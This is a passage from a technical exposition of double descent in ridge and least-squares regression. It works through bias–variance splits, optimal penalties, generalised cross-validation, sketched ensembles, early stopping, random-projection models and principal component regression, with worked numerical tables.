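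Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, prove the same formulas for the signal and noise terms with a relative error that goes to zero, so the predictions stay useful when the terms are tiny. They don't need d and n to be of similar size, and d can be infinite if the total variance is finite. We therefore don't have to decide whether a data set with 1,000 examples and 50 features belongs to a sequence with d fixed, one with d/n fixed, or one in between, which we can't tell from the data. Cheng and Montanari do restrict how quickly the eigenvalues may decay, but they recover several of the benign overfitting results with exact constants.

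### Splitting the signal term

The signal term holds one set of training inputs fixed. Atanasov and colleagues split it further by averaging the estimator over training sets. The averaged coefficient along direction i is sᵢθᵢ/(sᵢ + κ), and the error of this averaged estimator is the squared bias:

bias² ≈ κ² Σᵢ sᵢθᵢ²/(sᵢ + κ)².

The remaining excess error is variance:

variance ≈ df2/(n − df2) × (bias² + σ²).

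So the signal term is A times the squared bias, and df2/n is the share of it that comes from having one particular set of inputs. This share is one half for identity covariance with d = 2n, as in Nakkiran's split, and about a tenth in the two-level example.

Unrecovered signal adds to the variance exactly as label noise does. This explains how a fit can lose 110% of a signal in the weak directions. The averaged estimator misses 98% of the signal, and the missing part disturbs the other coefficients as noise would, adding 0.119 × 98%, or about 12%. Test error can therefore peak without label noise when groups of eigenvalues have very different sizes.

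Label noise has no effect unless the inputs also vary. If we fix the noise values and average over many draws of the inputs, the noise's contribution cancels. Atanasov and colleagues therefore attribute the whole noise term to the interaction between noise and inputs.

### The distribution of the interpolator

Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, go beyond squared errors and describe the distribution of the fitted coefficients. For d > n, the coefficients of the minimum-norm interpolator behave like those of a ridge fit to a much simpler problem, in which we observe each true coefficient once with independent normal noise. In the eigenvector directions, this simpler fit is

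θ̂ᵢ ≈ sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ) × (θᵢ + ω gᵢ/√(n sᵢ)),

where the gᵢ are independent standard normal numbers. The penalty κ solves df1(κ) = n as before. The effective noise ω² is larger than σ² and equals the total test error.

This second fact gives another explanation of the amplification factor. The excess error of the simpler fit is bias² + ω²df2/n, so

ω² = σ² + bias² + ω² df2/n.

Errors in some coefficients act as extra noise when the others are estimated, which causes further errors. Each round multiplies the noise by df2/n, so the rounds together amplify the original noise by a factor of A = 1 + df2/n + (df2/n)² + …. This sum diverges at the threshold, where df2/n reaches 1.

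As a check, take identity covariance with 500 examples, 1,000 features, r² = 4 and σ² = 1. Here κ = 1 and the total test error is 4, so ω = 2. Each fitted coefficient is half its true value plus a normal error with standard deviation 1/√500, or about 0.045. Summing the squared errors over all coefficients gives 1 + 2 = 3, which matches the excess error from the earlier formula.

The approximation holds for any function of the coefficients that changes no faster than the coefficients do, uniformly over ridge penalties down to zero. Han and Xu use it to compute errors such as the sum of |θ̂ⱼ − θ*ⱼ|^q for any fixed q of at least 1. These errors also depend on the singular vectors of X, so eigenvalue methods can't easily compute them. The result assumes the proportional limit and a Σ without very small eigenvalues. For non-Gaussian features, it covers most choices of θ* in a ball, but not necessarily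 all.

Han and Xu contrast this description with the benign overfitting account, in which weak directions act like a penalty on the strong ones. That account requires a covariance with enough weak directions, and its bounds contain unspecified constants. The effective ridge κ is the exact strength of the implicit penalty, and it is positive even for identity covariance, which has no weak directions.

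They also expect their approach to extend to interpolators without an explicit formula, such as the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Calculations with Gaussian features may be less reliable for these interpolators. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) recovers Bartlett and colleagues' criteria for the ordinary minimum-norm fit, but shows that for the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, whether overfitting is benign can depend sharply on whether the features are Gaussian.

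## Third case: ridge penalties, averaging and early stopping

The infinite peak at d = n occurs only in the limit λ → 0. Any positive penalty keeps the error finite, because ridge regression adds λ to every eigenvalue of Σ̂ before inverting the matrix. Averaging several fits and stopping gradient descent early also lower the error near the peak.

### The height of the peak

For Σ = I, df2/n is g/(1 + κ)², where g = d/n. The equation for κ gives g = (1 + κ)(1 − λ/κ), so

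df2/n = (κ − λ)/(κ(1 + κ)).

With λ fixed, this is largest at κ = λ + √(λ² + λ), which corresponds to d/n = 1 + λ. Atanasov and colleagues report the same position. The noise term there simplifies to σ²/(2κ):

| λ | d/n at the peak | κ | Noise term | Signal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.033 | 15.3σ² | 0.016r² |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 4.5σ² | 0.055r² |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.43 | 1.2σ² | 0.20r² |
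| 1 | 2 | 2.41 | 0.21σ² | 0.60r² |

For small λ, the noise peak is about σ²/(2√λ), so quadrupling the penalty halves the peak. A larger penalty also removes more of the signal from the fit, and the best penalty balances these two effects.

### The best penalty

For normal features with Σ = I, the average excess error is a sum over the eigenvalues μ of Σ̂, with one term for each:

((r²/d)λ² + (σ²/n)μ) / (μ + λ)².

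The first part is lost signal and the second is fitted noise. The derivative of this term with respect to λ is proportional to μ((r²/d)λ − σ²/n), which is zero at

λ = (d/n)σ²/r²

for every μ. All directions in the data therefore have the same best penalty. Written as nλ, it is the noise variance divided by the average squared coefficient r²/d, and it doesn't depend on n.

In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) use this to prove that more data never raises the expected test error of a ridge fit with the best penalty. At that penalty, each term equals σ²/(nμ + nλ), where nμ is an eigenvalue of XᵀX. A new example can't lower any eigenvalue of XᵀX, and nλ stays the same, so no term can grow. The theorem holds for every n, d, σ and θ*, without a large-dimensional limit. It assumes independent standard normal features, labels that are linear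 in the features with constant noise variance, and a penalty tuned to the true σ² and r². The error also never rises with n if nλ is fixed at any larger value.

With r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the large-dimensional formulas give:

| d/n | Excess error without a penalty | Best λ | Excess error with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.225 | 1.40 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.25 | 1.56 |
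| 1.1 | 10.4 | 0.275 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 3.71 | 2.5 | 3.69 |

The last column rises steadily with d/n. In this case, the second descent only reduces the extra error caused by leaving out the penalty.

The theorem doesn't extend to all data. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a counterexample with non-Gaussian features and noise whose variance depends on the input, where even optimally tuned ridge regression gets worse with more data. They conjecture, after many numerical checks, that tuning is enough to prevent this when the features are Gaussian and correlated. They also prove that a penalty depending on Σ works. For example, penalising θᵀΣθ has the same effect as rescaling the features to have identity covariance, and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate Σ. In their experiments, tuned penalties also removed the peak in test error for random-feature classifiers and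 convolutional neural networks.

### When the best penalty is zero or negative

For a general covariance, we can differentiate the error formula from the previous case with respect to κ. The result is that a larger penalty lowers the total test error as long as

nκ θ̄² < total test error,

where θ̄² is the average of the squared coefficients θᵢ² with weights sᵢ²/(sᵢ + κ)³. If the coefficients have no special relation to Σ, θ̄² is r²/d, and the best penalty is again (d/n)σ²/r², whatever the covariance. Without label noise it is therefore zero.

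If the signal lies along strong directions, the best penalty can be negative. In the earlier two-level example, 0.1n directions of variance 100 carry all the signal, and the other 100n directions have variance 0.01. Let V be the variance of the signal. For the minimum-norm fit, nκθ̄² is 0.0128V and the total test error is 0.0001V + 1.12σ². Once V exceeds about 88σ², nκθ̄² is larger than the test error, so raising the penalty from zero makes the fit worse and lowering it below zero helps. When V is 1,000σ², the best penalty is about −0.46, which lowers the test error from 1.25σ² to 1.18σ².

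The weak directions already act on the strong ones like a penalty of about 1, which is more than is useful with so little label noise. A negative λ cancels part of this penalty. Here λ must stay above about −0.8, because the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ̂ is about 0.8 and must remain positive after λ is added. Patil and LeJeune (2024), in *Asymptotically free sketched ridge ensembles*, note that the best penalty is negative more often when we average fits to randomly compressed features.

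### Estimating the test error from the training data

In practice we know neither σ² nor θ*, so we need another way to choose λ. The training error is too low, but by a predictable factor. By the leave-one-out argument, training on an example divides the model's error on it by about κ/λ. Before we add the example, it is new to the model, so its expected squared error is the test error. Hence

test error ≈ (κ/λ)² × training error,

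with label noise included on both sides. The factor κ/λ is the S-transform of the sampling noise W. Atanasov and colleagues reach the same identity by computing the training error directly and finding the formula for the total test error multiplied by (λ/κ)².

Since κ/λ = 1/(1 − df1(κ)/n), and df1(κ) is close to tr(Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹), we can compute the factor without knowing Σ:

test error ≈ training error / (1 − tr(Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹)/n)².

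This is generalised cross-validation, which statisticians have used since the 1970s. With d = 2n, r² = 4, σ² = 1 and the best penalty of 0.5, the training error is 0.281 and κ/λ is 3.56, so the estimate is 3.56, which equals the excess error of 2.56 plus the noise. The two figures of 3.56 match because, for Σ = I, the product of training error and test error at the best penalty is always σ⁴.

The formula even works for an interpolator. As λ goes to zero with d > n, the training error and the denominator both vanish, but their ratio tends to

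n yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²y / (tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹))².

So the training data can reveal the test error of a model that fits them perfectly.

Ordinary cross-validation with a few folds trains each model on fewer than n examples. Double descent makes this problem worse because the smaller sample moves the model along the curve. Suppose d = n/2 and there is no penalty, so the true excess error is σ². Two-fold cross-validation then trains each model on n/2 examples, exactly at the threshold, where the expected error is infinite.

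Patil and LeJeune tested generalised cross-validation on text data with 20,000 examples and gene-expression data with 356. It matched the measured test error closely, while two-fold cross-validation was less accurate, especially on the smaller set. Their theory doesn't assume that the labels are linear in the features. It also covers more than squared error. With h = tr(Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹)/n, they replace each training prediction ŷᵢ by

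(ŷᵢ − h yᵢ)/(1 − h),

which removes the pull of an example's own label. In large dimensions, the corrected predictions and labels have the same joint distribution as predictions and labels on new data, so they can supply classification errors and prediction intervals too.

### Correlated examples

Generalised cross-validation relies on each example being new to a model trained on the others. Suppose a data file of n rows contains every example twice, label included, so only n/2 rows are distinct. The duplicates don't change the ridge fit or its training error. If h = 0.3, the formula multiplies the training error by 1/0.7² = 2.04. But the fit uses only n/2 distinct examples, which doubles h to 0.6, so the correct factor is 1/(1 − 0.6)² = 6.25, about three times as large.

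Time series cause a milder form of the same problem, because an example's neighbours in time contain much of the same information. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, first posted in 2024, proposes a corrected estimator. Let K be the matrix of correlations between examples, and choose κ̃ so that the average of k/(k + κ̃) over the eigenvalues k of K equals h. Let h₂ be the average of the squares of these fractions. Then

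test error ≈ (κ/λ) · h/(h − h₂) × training error,

where κ includes the extra factor for correlated examples from the free-probability derivation. For the duplicated file, half the eigenvalues of K are 2 and half are 0, so the fractions are 0.6 and 0, and h₂ is 0.18. Both factors are 2.5, and their product is 6.25. Without correlations, both factors are 1/(1 − h), which gives the usual formula.

The correction requires an estimate of K, which is easier to obtain if the correlations depend only on the time between examples. It also requires the label noise to have the same correlations as the inputs. Otherwise the training error is not proportional to the test error, and no such estimator exists unless we know the noise level.

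The peak also depends on the noise correlations. Suppose the correlation between inputs decays as exp(−time/ξ), with ξ much larger than the spacing of the examples. If the noise is correlated in the same way, the correlations multiply a small penalty by about ξ near the threshold, which lowers the peak. The peak is still infinite at λ = 0. If the noise is independent, the noise term of the minimum-norm fit is larger by a factor of tr(K⁻¹)/n, which is also about ξ.

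Another mistake is to test on data recorded just after the training period, which greatly overstates how well the model will forecast in the long run. For ξ = 100, the same paper's approximation puts the error five time steps ahead at about a tenth of the error on independent data.

### Averaging separate fits

Suppose we have M independent data sets of n examples each, fit a model to each, and average the coefficients. The average has the same expected value as a single fit, so its bias is the same. The fits' deviations from that expected value are independent, so averaging divides the variance by M:

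excess error ≈ bias² + (1/M) · df2/(n − df2) · (bias² + σ²).

Atanasov and colleagues note that κ doesn't change as we average more fits. The average still recovers only a fraction s/(s + κ) of each coefficient.

For minimum-norm fits with Σ = I, d = 2n, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 2. We can compare averaging M fits with one fit to all Mn examples:

| M | Excess error of the averaged fits | Excess error of one pooled fit |
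|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | infinite |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.25 |

Pooling two data sets puts the fit exactly at the peak of its test-error curve, so here it is better to fit them separately. A ridge penalty makes separate fits unnecessary, since one pooled fit with the best λ has an error of 1.56 at M = 2.

### Averaging random sketches

With only one data set, we can still create different fits by compressing the features at random. Let F be a random d × p matrix, called a sketch. Each fit replaces the d features by p random combinations, the columns of XF, and F turns the p fitted coefficients back into d. Patil and LeJeune average M such fits, each with its own sketch. Their starting point is the equivalence

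F(FᵀΣ̂F + λI)⁻¹Fᵀ ≃ (Σ̂ + λ′I)⁻¹.

The new penalty λ′ is λ times the S-transform of FFᵀ, evaluated at −tr(Σ̂(Σ̂ + λ′I)⁻¹)/d. This is the same relation that connects λ to κ, except that the noise now comes from the sketch and the fixed matrix is Σ̂. It requires FFᵀ to be asymptotically free of Σ̂, which is true for uniformly random projections. Experiments suggest it also holds for faster, practical sketches such as CountSketch, which adds each feature, with a random sign, to one of p totals.

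If FFᵀ equals the identity on average, λ′ is at least as large as λ. An average over very many sketches therefore behaves like ridge regression on all the features with a larger penalty, and a finite number M adds a variance proportional to 1/M. Even with λ = 0 the sketches act as a penalty. For p < n, λ′ is then the penalty at which

tr(Σ̂(Σ̂ + λ′I)⁻¹) = p,

so choosing p amounts to choosing a ridge penalty.

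In the example with d = 2n, the best penalty of 0.5 corresponds to p = 0.72n. A single unpenalised fit to that many random combinations has an excess error of 11.7, far worse than predicting zero. Averaging two fits reduces the error to 7.1, and averaging very many reduces it to 2.56, the same as the best ridge fit. Because averaging two fits halves the variance, twice the two-fit error minus the single-fit error also gives 2.56. Patil and LeJeune use this to estimate the error of a large ridge regression from small sketched ones, without fitting the large model.

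Generalised cross-validation remains accurate for any number of feature sketches, but it fails for finite ensembles that sketch the examples. When each model trains on a random subset, for instance, its average error over the whole data set mixes training error with test error, and a single factor can't correct both.

### Training time as a penalty

Gradient descent from zero eventually reaches the minimum-norm fit when d > n, but we can stop it earlier. With small steps it follows the gradient flow

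dθ/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xθ)/n,

where t is n times the step size times the number of steps. Along an eigenvector of Σ̂ with eigenvalue μ, the flow has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−tμ) of the final coefficient by time t. Ridge regression reaches a fraction μ/(μ + λ). Both fractions are close to 1 for large eigenvalues and close to 0 for small ones, and 1/t plays the part of λ. The tiny eigenvalues that cause the peak have almost no effect until t is very large.

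At d = n, with Σ = I, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the excess error starts at 4 and falls to its minimum of 1.60 at t ≈ 2.5. It rises to 6.3 by t = 100 and then grows roughly as 0.66σ²√t. Stopping at the right time is thus nearly as good as using the best ridge penalty, which gives 1.56. Early stopping can't do better here because ridge with λ = (d/n)σ²/r² gives exactly the fraction that minimises the average error along each eigenvector, μ/(μ + λ), and no single stopping time gives this fraction for every μ.

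### Two penalties at once

When Σ isn't the identity, the signal term at time t is

θ*ᵀ exp(−tΣ̂) Σ exp(−tΣ̂) θ*.

A Fourier integral expresses exp(−tΣ̂) as a combination of the resolvents (Σ̂ + iωI)⁻¹ over all frequencies ω. The two exponentials need separate frequencies, because the Σ between them doesn't commute with Σ̂. The earlier formula for a product of two resolvents covers only equal penalties. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*, extend it to any two penalties λ₁ and λ₂:

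(Σ̂ + λ₁I)⁻¹ B (Σ̂ + λ₂I)⁻¹ ≃ (κ₁κ₂/(λ₁λ₂)) G₁(B + bΣ)G₂,

b = tr(ΣG₁BG₂)/(n − tr(Σ²G₁G₂)).

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the effective ridges for the two penalties, and G₁ = (Σ + κ₁I)⁻¹ and G₂ = (Σ + κ₂I)⁻¹. The proof again sums diagrams without crossings. The bΣ term is the sum of the diagrams in which an arc passes over B and connects the two resolvents. For B = Σ, the right-hand side is G₁ΣG₂ multiplied by κ₁κ₂/(λ₁λ₂) and by a two-frequency amplification factor, 1/(1 − tr(Σ²G₁G₂)/n). Integrating over both frequencies gives the test error at any time, and the limit t → ∞ recovers the ridgeless formula.

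The same paper adds the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Let χ be the learning rate divided by the batch size. For small learning rates, the test error is approximately

gradient-flow error(t) + χ ∫₀ᵗ m(t − s) × training error(s) ds,  with m(t) = tr(ΣΣ̂ exp(−2tΣ̂)).

At each time s, the random choice of batch disturbs the coefficients by an amount that depends on the current training error. Later steps gradually undo the disturbance, and m measures how much of its effect on the test error remains. The training error obeys a similar equation with Σ̂ in place of Σ, and it stays bounded only if χ tr(Σ̂) is below 2. The derivation treats the features as Gaussian and drops a term that is small in high dimensions.

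Under this equation, the training error goes to zero above the threshold (d > n), so the disturbances die out and the final fit is the minimum-norm interpolator. Below it (d < n), the training error can't fall below about σ²(1 − d/n), so training at a constant learning rate leaves a permanent extra error. With χ tr(Σ̂) = 0.2 and d = n/2, this extra error is about 0.06σ², on top of the σ² from least squares.

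### Peaks in training time

*Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (Bodin and Macris, 2021) solves the gradient flow for a two-layer neural network whose first layer is random and fixed. The solution assumes without proof that certain random quantities approach their averages as the dimensions grow, but it closely matches simulations. At the interpolation threshold, the test error dips between training times of about 1 and 10, before the peak forms. With many more features than examples, the test error falls in two stages, the second long after the training error has levelled off.

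For some settings, the error falls, rises and falls again during a single training run, forming a long bump rather than a sharp spike. Bodin and Macris find this with twice as many features as examples, a small penalty, and relatively strong label noise and large random starting weights.

Linear regression can produce a similar bump, whose cause is easy to identify. With Σ = I, d = 2n, r² = 4, σ² = 4, λ = 0.001 and random starting coefficients of squared length 4 instead of zero, the excess error starts at 8. It falls to about 5.7 by t = 0.6, as the flow fits the directions that the data cover well, and then climbs back to almost 8 as it fits noise along the poorly covered ones. Half of the directions are missing from the data. Only the penalty shrinks the starting coefficients along these directions, which takes a time of about 1/λ = 1,000. The error then falls again, to about 6. A smaller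 penalty delays this second descent, and without a penalty it doesn't happen.

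## Fourth case: random projections of one fixed problem

Bach's objection, that changing d also changes the prediction problem, applies to most of the curves so far. Xu and Hsu (2019), in *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression*, had already raised it against the misspecified model of Hastie and colleagues. Bach's paper and Xu and Hsu's both fix the prediction problem and vary only m, the number of inputs the model may use. Xu and Hsu use the m directions in which the features vary most, while Bach uses m random combinations of the features.

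Let F be a random d × m matrix, independent of the data, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/m. The model takes the m numbers Fᵀx as inputs and fits one coefficient to each. With coefficients η, the prediction is x·Fη, so the fitted coefficients η̂ give the estimate θ̂ = Fη̂ of θ*. For m > n, η̂ is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. F is the sketch from the previous case, but here there is only one, and the model's size is m, which can be larger than d.

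### Two sources of noise

With a ridge penalty on η, the solution is

θ̂ = F(FᵀΣ̂F + λI)⁻¹FᵀXᵀy/n.

The matrix FᵀΣ̂F has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a product of three matrices: the population covariance Σ, the sampling noise W and the projection noise FFᵀ. If the entries of F are normal, FFᵀ is a white Wishart matrix like W, with m in place of n. At −df1(κ)/d, the two noise matrices have the S-transforms

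S_W = 1/(1 − df1(κ)/n),  S_FFᵀ = 1/(1 − df1(κ)/m).

The three matrices are asymptotically free, so κ is λ times both factors:

λ = κ(1 − df1(κ)/n)(1 − df1(κ)/m).

Atanasov and colleagues derive this in two stages, first for the sampling noise and then for the projection. The recovered fractions, averaged over data sets and projections, are again s/(s + κ).

For λ > 0, both brackets are positive, so df1(κ) is below both m and n. As λ goes to zero, κ falls until df1(κ) reaches min(m, n). If d is smaller than both m and n, κ goes to zero instead, the projections lose no information, and the error is that of ordinary least squares. From here on, we assume d > n. We write κ_m and κ_n for the solutions of df1(κ) = m and df1(κ) = n. As we add projections, the effective ridge is κ_m, which falls until m = n, and after that it stays at κ_n.

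### Bach's formulas

Below the threshold, the m inputs can't express the whole signal. The missing part has variance

U(κ) = κ Σᵢ sᵢθᵢ²/(sᵢ + κ)

at κ = κ_m, where θᵢ is again the true coefficient along the i-th eigenvector. In this notation, Bach's theorem for m < n is

signal term ≈ U(κ_m)/(1 − m/n),

noise term ≈ σ²m/(n − m),

and for m > n it is

signal term ≈ κ_n² Σᵢ sᵢθᵢ²/(sᵢ + κ_n)² / (1 − df2(κ_n)/n) + U(κ_n) · n/(m − n),

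noise term ≈ σ² df2(κ_n)/(n − df2(κ_n)) + σ² · n/(m − n).

Bach proves this by averaging over the two random matrices one at a time. For m < n he starts with X and keeps F fixed, which leaves ordinary least squares on m inputs. For normal features, the part of the signal that these inputs can't express is independent of them, so it acts as extra label noise, just like the omitted features in the first case. If U is its variance, the excess error is

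U + (U + σ²) · m/(n − m),

which splits into the two terms above. It remains to average U over F. The columns of Σ^½F look like m training inputs with covariance Σ, up to scale, and U is the squared length of the part of Σ^½θ* that is perpendicular to all of them. The ridgeless equivalent with m in place of n turns this into U(κ_m).

For m > n he reverses the order. Keep X fixed, and let Π again project onto the directions perpendicular to the training inputs. Averaging over F gives

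signal term ≈ θ*ᵀΠΣΠθ* + θ*ᵀ(I − Π)θ* · tr(ΣΠ)/(m − n),

noise term ≈ σ² tr(ΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²X) + σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹) · tr(ΣΠ)/(m − n).

The first part of each line is the error of the minimum-norm fit to all d features. To evaluate the second parts, we use tr(ΣΠ) ≈ nκ_n, tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹) ≈ 1/κ_n and I − Π ≃ Σ(Σ + κ_nI)⁻¹. The factors of κ_n cancel in the noise term, so the extra noise is σ²n/(m − n) for every covariance.

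This order makes the first step easy. When m < n, there are more examples than inputs, and when m > n, there are more projections than directions in the data. In both cases, the effective ridge in the first step goes to zero as λ does.

Both terms diverge at m = n, so the peak appears even without label noise.

Above the threshold, the excess error is that of the minimum-norm fit to the original features plus

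(U(κ_n) + σ²) · n/(m − n).

Only the last factor depends on m, and it shrinks as m grows, so adding projections always lowers the error. The extra error arises because the fit minimizes the norm of η rather than the norm of θ. F stretches some directions more than others, and a coefficient vector along a stretched direction requires a smaller η. As m grows, FFᵀ approaches the identity and this distortion disappears. Bach points out that we don't need a very large m to reach the limit, because we can compute the minimum-norm fit to the original features directly.

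### Equal variances

For Σ = I, df1(κ) = d/(1 + κ), so κ_m = d/m − 1 and U(κ_m) = r²(1 − m/d). Below the threshold the signal term is

r²(1 − m/d)/(1 − m/n).

When d > n, the denominator shrinks proportionally faster than the numerator, so the signal term rises from the first projection onwards. Above the threshold, with d = 2n, we have κ_n = 1 and df2/n = 1/2, and the signal term is

0.5r²(1 + n/(m − n)).

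The noise term is σ²m/(n − m) below the threshold and σ²m/(m − n) above it. For r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the errors are:

| m/n | Signal term | Noise term | Excess test error | Excess test error, perpendicular projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| 1.1 | 22 | 11 | 33 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
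| 10 | 2.22 | 1.11 | 3.33 | – |
| unlimited | 2 | 1 | 3 | – |

At m = 2n there are as many projections as features, but the excess error is 6, twice that of the minimum-norm fit to the features themselves. Atanasov and colleagues explain that a matrix of independent normal entries adds noise as well as projecting. For the last column, they replace the columns of F with perpendicular vectors of equal length. Above the threshold, this multiplies the extra error by (1 − m/d)/(1 − n/d), which is zero at m = d, where F is just a rotation. Below the threshold, least squares depends only on the span of the columns, so both kinds of projection give the same error. With Σ = I, perpendicular projections give the same errors as random subsets of normal features.

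### When the first descent appears

As we add the first few projections, κ_m is about tr(Σ)/m. Each projection then removes about θ*ᵀΣ²θ*/tr(Σ) from the missing signal. It also increases the error by (V + σ²)/n, where V = θ*ᵀΣθ* is the variance of the signal, because at this stage nearly the whole signal still acts as noise. The error therefore falls at first only if

n θ*ᵀΣ²θ*/tr(Σ) > V + σ².

If the eigenvalues are equal, the left-hand side is nV/d, which is less than V when d > n. So the first descent requires unequal eigenvalues, whatever the direction of θ*, and enough of the signal must lie along the strong directions.

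If the coefficients have no special relation to Σ, the condition becomes

R₀(1 + σ²/V) < n,

where R₀ = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²) is the effective rank from the benign overfitting theorem, applied to all the directions. In the published version of his paper, Bach notes that earlier work on this model considered only equal eigenvalues, for which R₀ = d, and so didn't find the U-shaped part of the curve.

### Bach's experiments

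Bach simulated n = 200 examples with d = 400 features, once with eigenvalues proportional to 1/k for k = 1, …, 400 and once with equal eigenvalues. He drew a single θ* at random, scaled it so that V = 1, and averaged over 40 draws of the data and the projections, both built from random signs. Below the threshold, the signal term was U-shaped when the eigenvalues were proportional to 1/k and only rose when they were equal. The formulas closely matched the simulations in both cases, although his theorem requires the eigenvalues to stay between fixed positive bounds as d grows, and eigenvalues proportional to 1/k don't.

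The effective rank explains the difference. R₀ is about 26 for eigenvalues proportional to 1/k and 400 for equal eigenvalues, and only the first is below n = 200. When θ* has no special relation to Σ, the signal term also has a simpler form on both sides of the threshold:

signal term ≈ (r²/d) κ · mn/|m − n|,

with κ equal to κ_m below the threshold and κ_n above it. For σ² = 0.25, the noise level in one of his plots, the formulas give:

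| Projections | Signal term, eigenvalues ∝ 1/k | Noise term, eigenvalues ∝ 1/k | Excess test error, eigenvalues ∝ 1/k | Excess test error, equal eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 1.19 |
| 180 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 4.42 | 7.75 |
| 220 | 2.09 | 2.83 | 4.92 | 8.25 |
| 400 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 800 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
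| unlimited | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

With eigenvalues proportional to 1/k, the test error follows a full double descent curve for a single prediction problem. It falls to 0.74 at about 40 projections, rises to a peak, and then drops below 0.74 at about 600.

Which descent reaches the lower error depends on the noise. If σ² is 1 instead of 0.25, the lowest error below the threshold is about 0.85, reached with between 15 and 20 projections. With unlimited projections, the error is 1.51, which is worse than predicting zero. The two errors are about equal at σ² = 0.45.

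Ridge regression on the original features does better than either, with an excess error of 0.33 at σ² = 0.25 and the best penalty. Below the threshold and at the same κ, Bach's formulas for a projection are the ridge formulas with df1 in place of df2 and κ/(s + κ) in place of its square. Both replacements increase the error, which is why a projection does worse. The difference is due to the randomness of F, and it disappears if we average over many projections, as in the previous case.

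In a separate test, Bach checked how quickly the results approach their limit. He used a covariance with two distinct eigenvalues, for which κ_m solves a quadratic equation. He compared ten draws at each of n = 10, 100 and 1,000, with d = 2n. Single draws moved closer to the predicted curve as n increased, and their averages did so faster. He conjectures that the deviations are of order 1/√n for a single draw and 1/n for averages.

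### Several projections in a row

The free-probability derivation extends easily to a chain of random projections. Such a chain is a neural network with linear units in which only the last layer is trained. (The next case adds nonlinear units.) If the layers have widths m₁, …, m_L, each contributes its own S-transform, and

λ = κ(1 − df1(κ)/n)(1 − df1(κ)/m₁) ⋯ (1 − df1(κ)/m_L).

With no penalty, df1(κ) is now the smallest of n and all the widths. If the narrowest layer is narrower than n, Atanasov and colleagues' formulas are the same as for a single projection of that width. If every layer is wider than n, each adds (U(κ_n) + σ²) · n/(m_ℓ − n) to the error. In the example with equal variances, one layer of width 2n gives an excess error of 6, and three such layers give 12.

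### Principal component regression

We can replace the random combinations with the directions along which the features vary most. This is principal component regression, which statisticians have long used to avoid overfitting. Two papers analyse different methods under this name. Xu and Hsu proved in 2019 that the test error of their version has a double descent. Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön concluded in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression* (2024) that their version prevents the peak.

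Xu and Hsu assume that we know Σ. Their model uses its m strongest eigenvectors, with the minimum-norm fit when m > n. The features are normal, the eigenvalues are s_j = j^(−a) for some a > 0, and the true coefficients are random with equal variance in every direction. Without label noise, the error below the threshold is

(s_{m+1} + … + s_d) · n/(n − m),

the variance of the omitted components times the same factor as before. Adding a component helps as long as its variance is larger than the total omitted variance divided by n − m. This gives a U-shaped curve with one minimum. The error diverges at m = n, and Xu and Hsu prove that for every a, using all d components is better than using any number below n.

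For n = 300, d = 1,000 and a = 1, predicting zero has an error of about 7.5. The best model below the threshold uses 87 components and has an error of 3.4, while the model with all 1,000 has an error of 2.1. Xu and Hsu found that simulations match the curves closely even at n = 300. With label noise, which of these two models has the lower error depends on the noise level and on a, and if the noise is strong enough, it is best to use almost no components.

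In practice we rarely know Σ, so we use the eigenvectors of the sample covariance Σ̂ instead. Gedon and colleagues study this version. Their labels depend on a few hidden variables (ten in the main experiment). These variables create the same number of strong directions in the features, and all other directions have variance one. Their main plot has a different horizontal axis, d/n, and shows the error for several numbers of components k, such as 8, 10 or 50.

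Green and Romanov (2024), in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, call the version with known eigenvectors "oracle" regression. They stress that its error and its best number of components are completely different from those of the version with sample eigenvectors. With k sample components, the fit is

θ̂ = P_kθ* + noise,

where P_k projects onto the k strongest eigenvectors of Σ̂. On the training data, different sample components are exactly uncorrelated, so the omitted signal can't disturb the fitted coefficients. Known eigenvectors and random projections are uncorrelated or independent only in the population. On n examples they overlap by chance, which produces the factor n/(n − m).

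The label noise also behaves differently. Each sample component contributes

(σ²/n) · ŵᵢᵀΣŵᵢ/μᵢ

to the noise term, where μᵢ is its eigenvalue and ŵᵢ its eigenvector. Since we choose the components with the largest μᵢ, we never divide by a tiny number unless we keep nearly all of them and d is close to n. Directions chosen without looking at the training inputs offer no such protection at m = n.

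Consider the earlier example with Σ = I, d = 2n, r² = 4 and σ² = 1. Using 0.9n known eigenvectors gives an excess error of 31. With sample eigenvectors, the signal term is r²(1 − k/d), and a component is worth keeping if

μᵢ > (d/n)σ²/r²,

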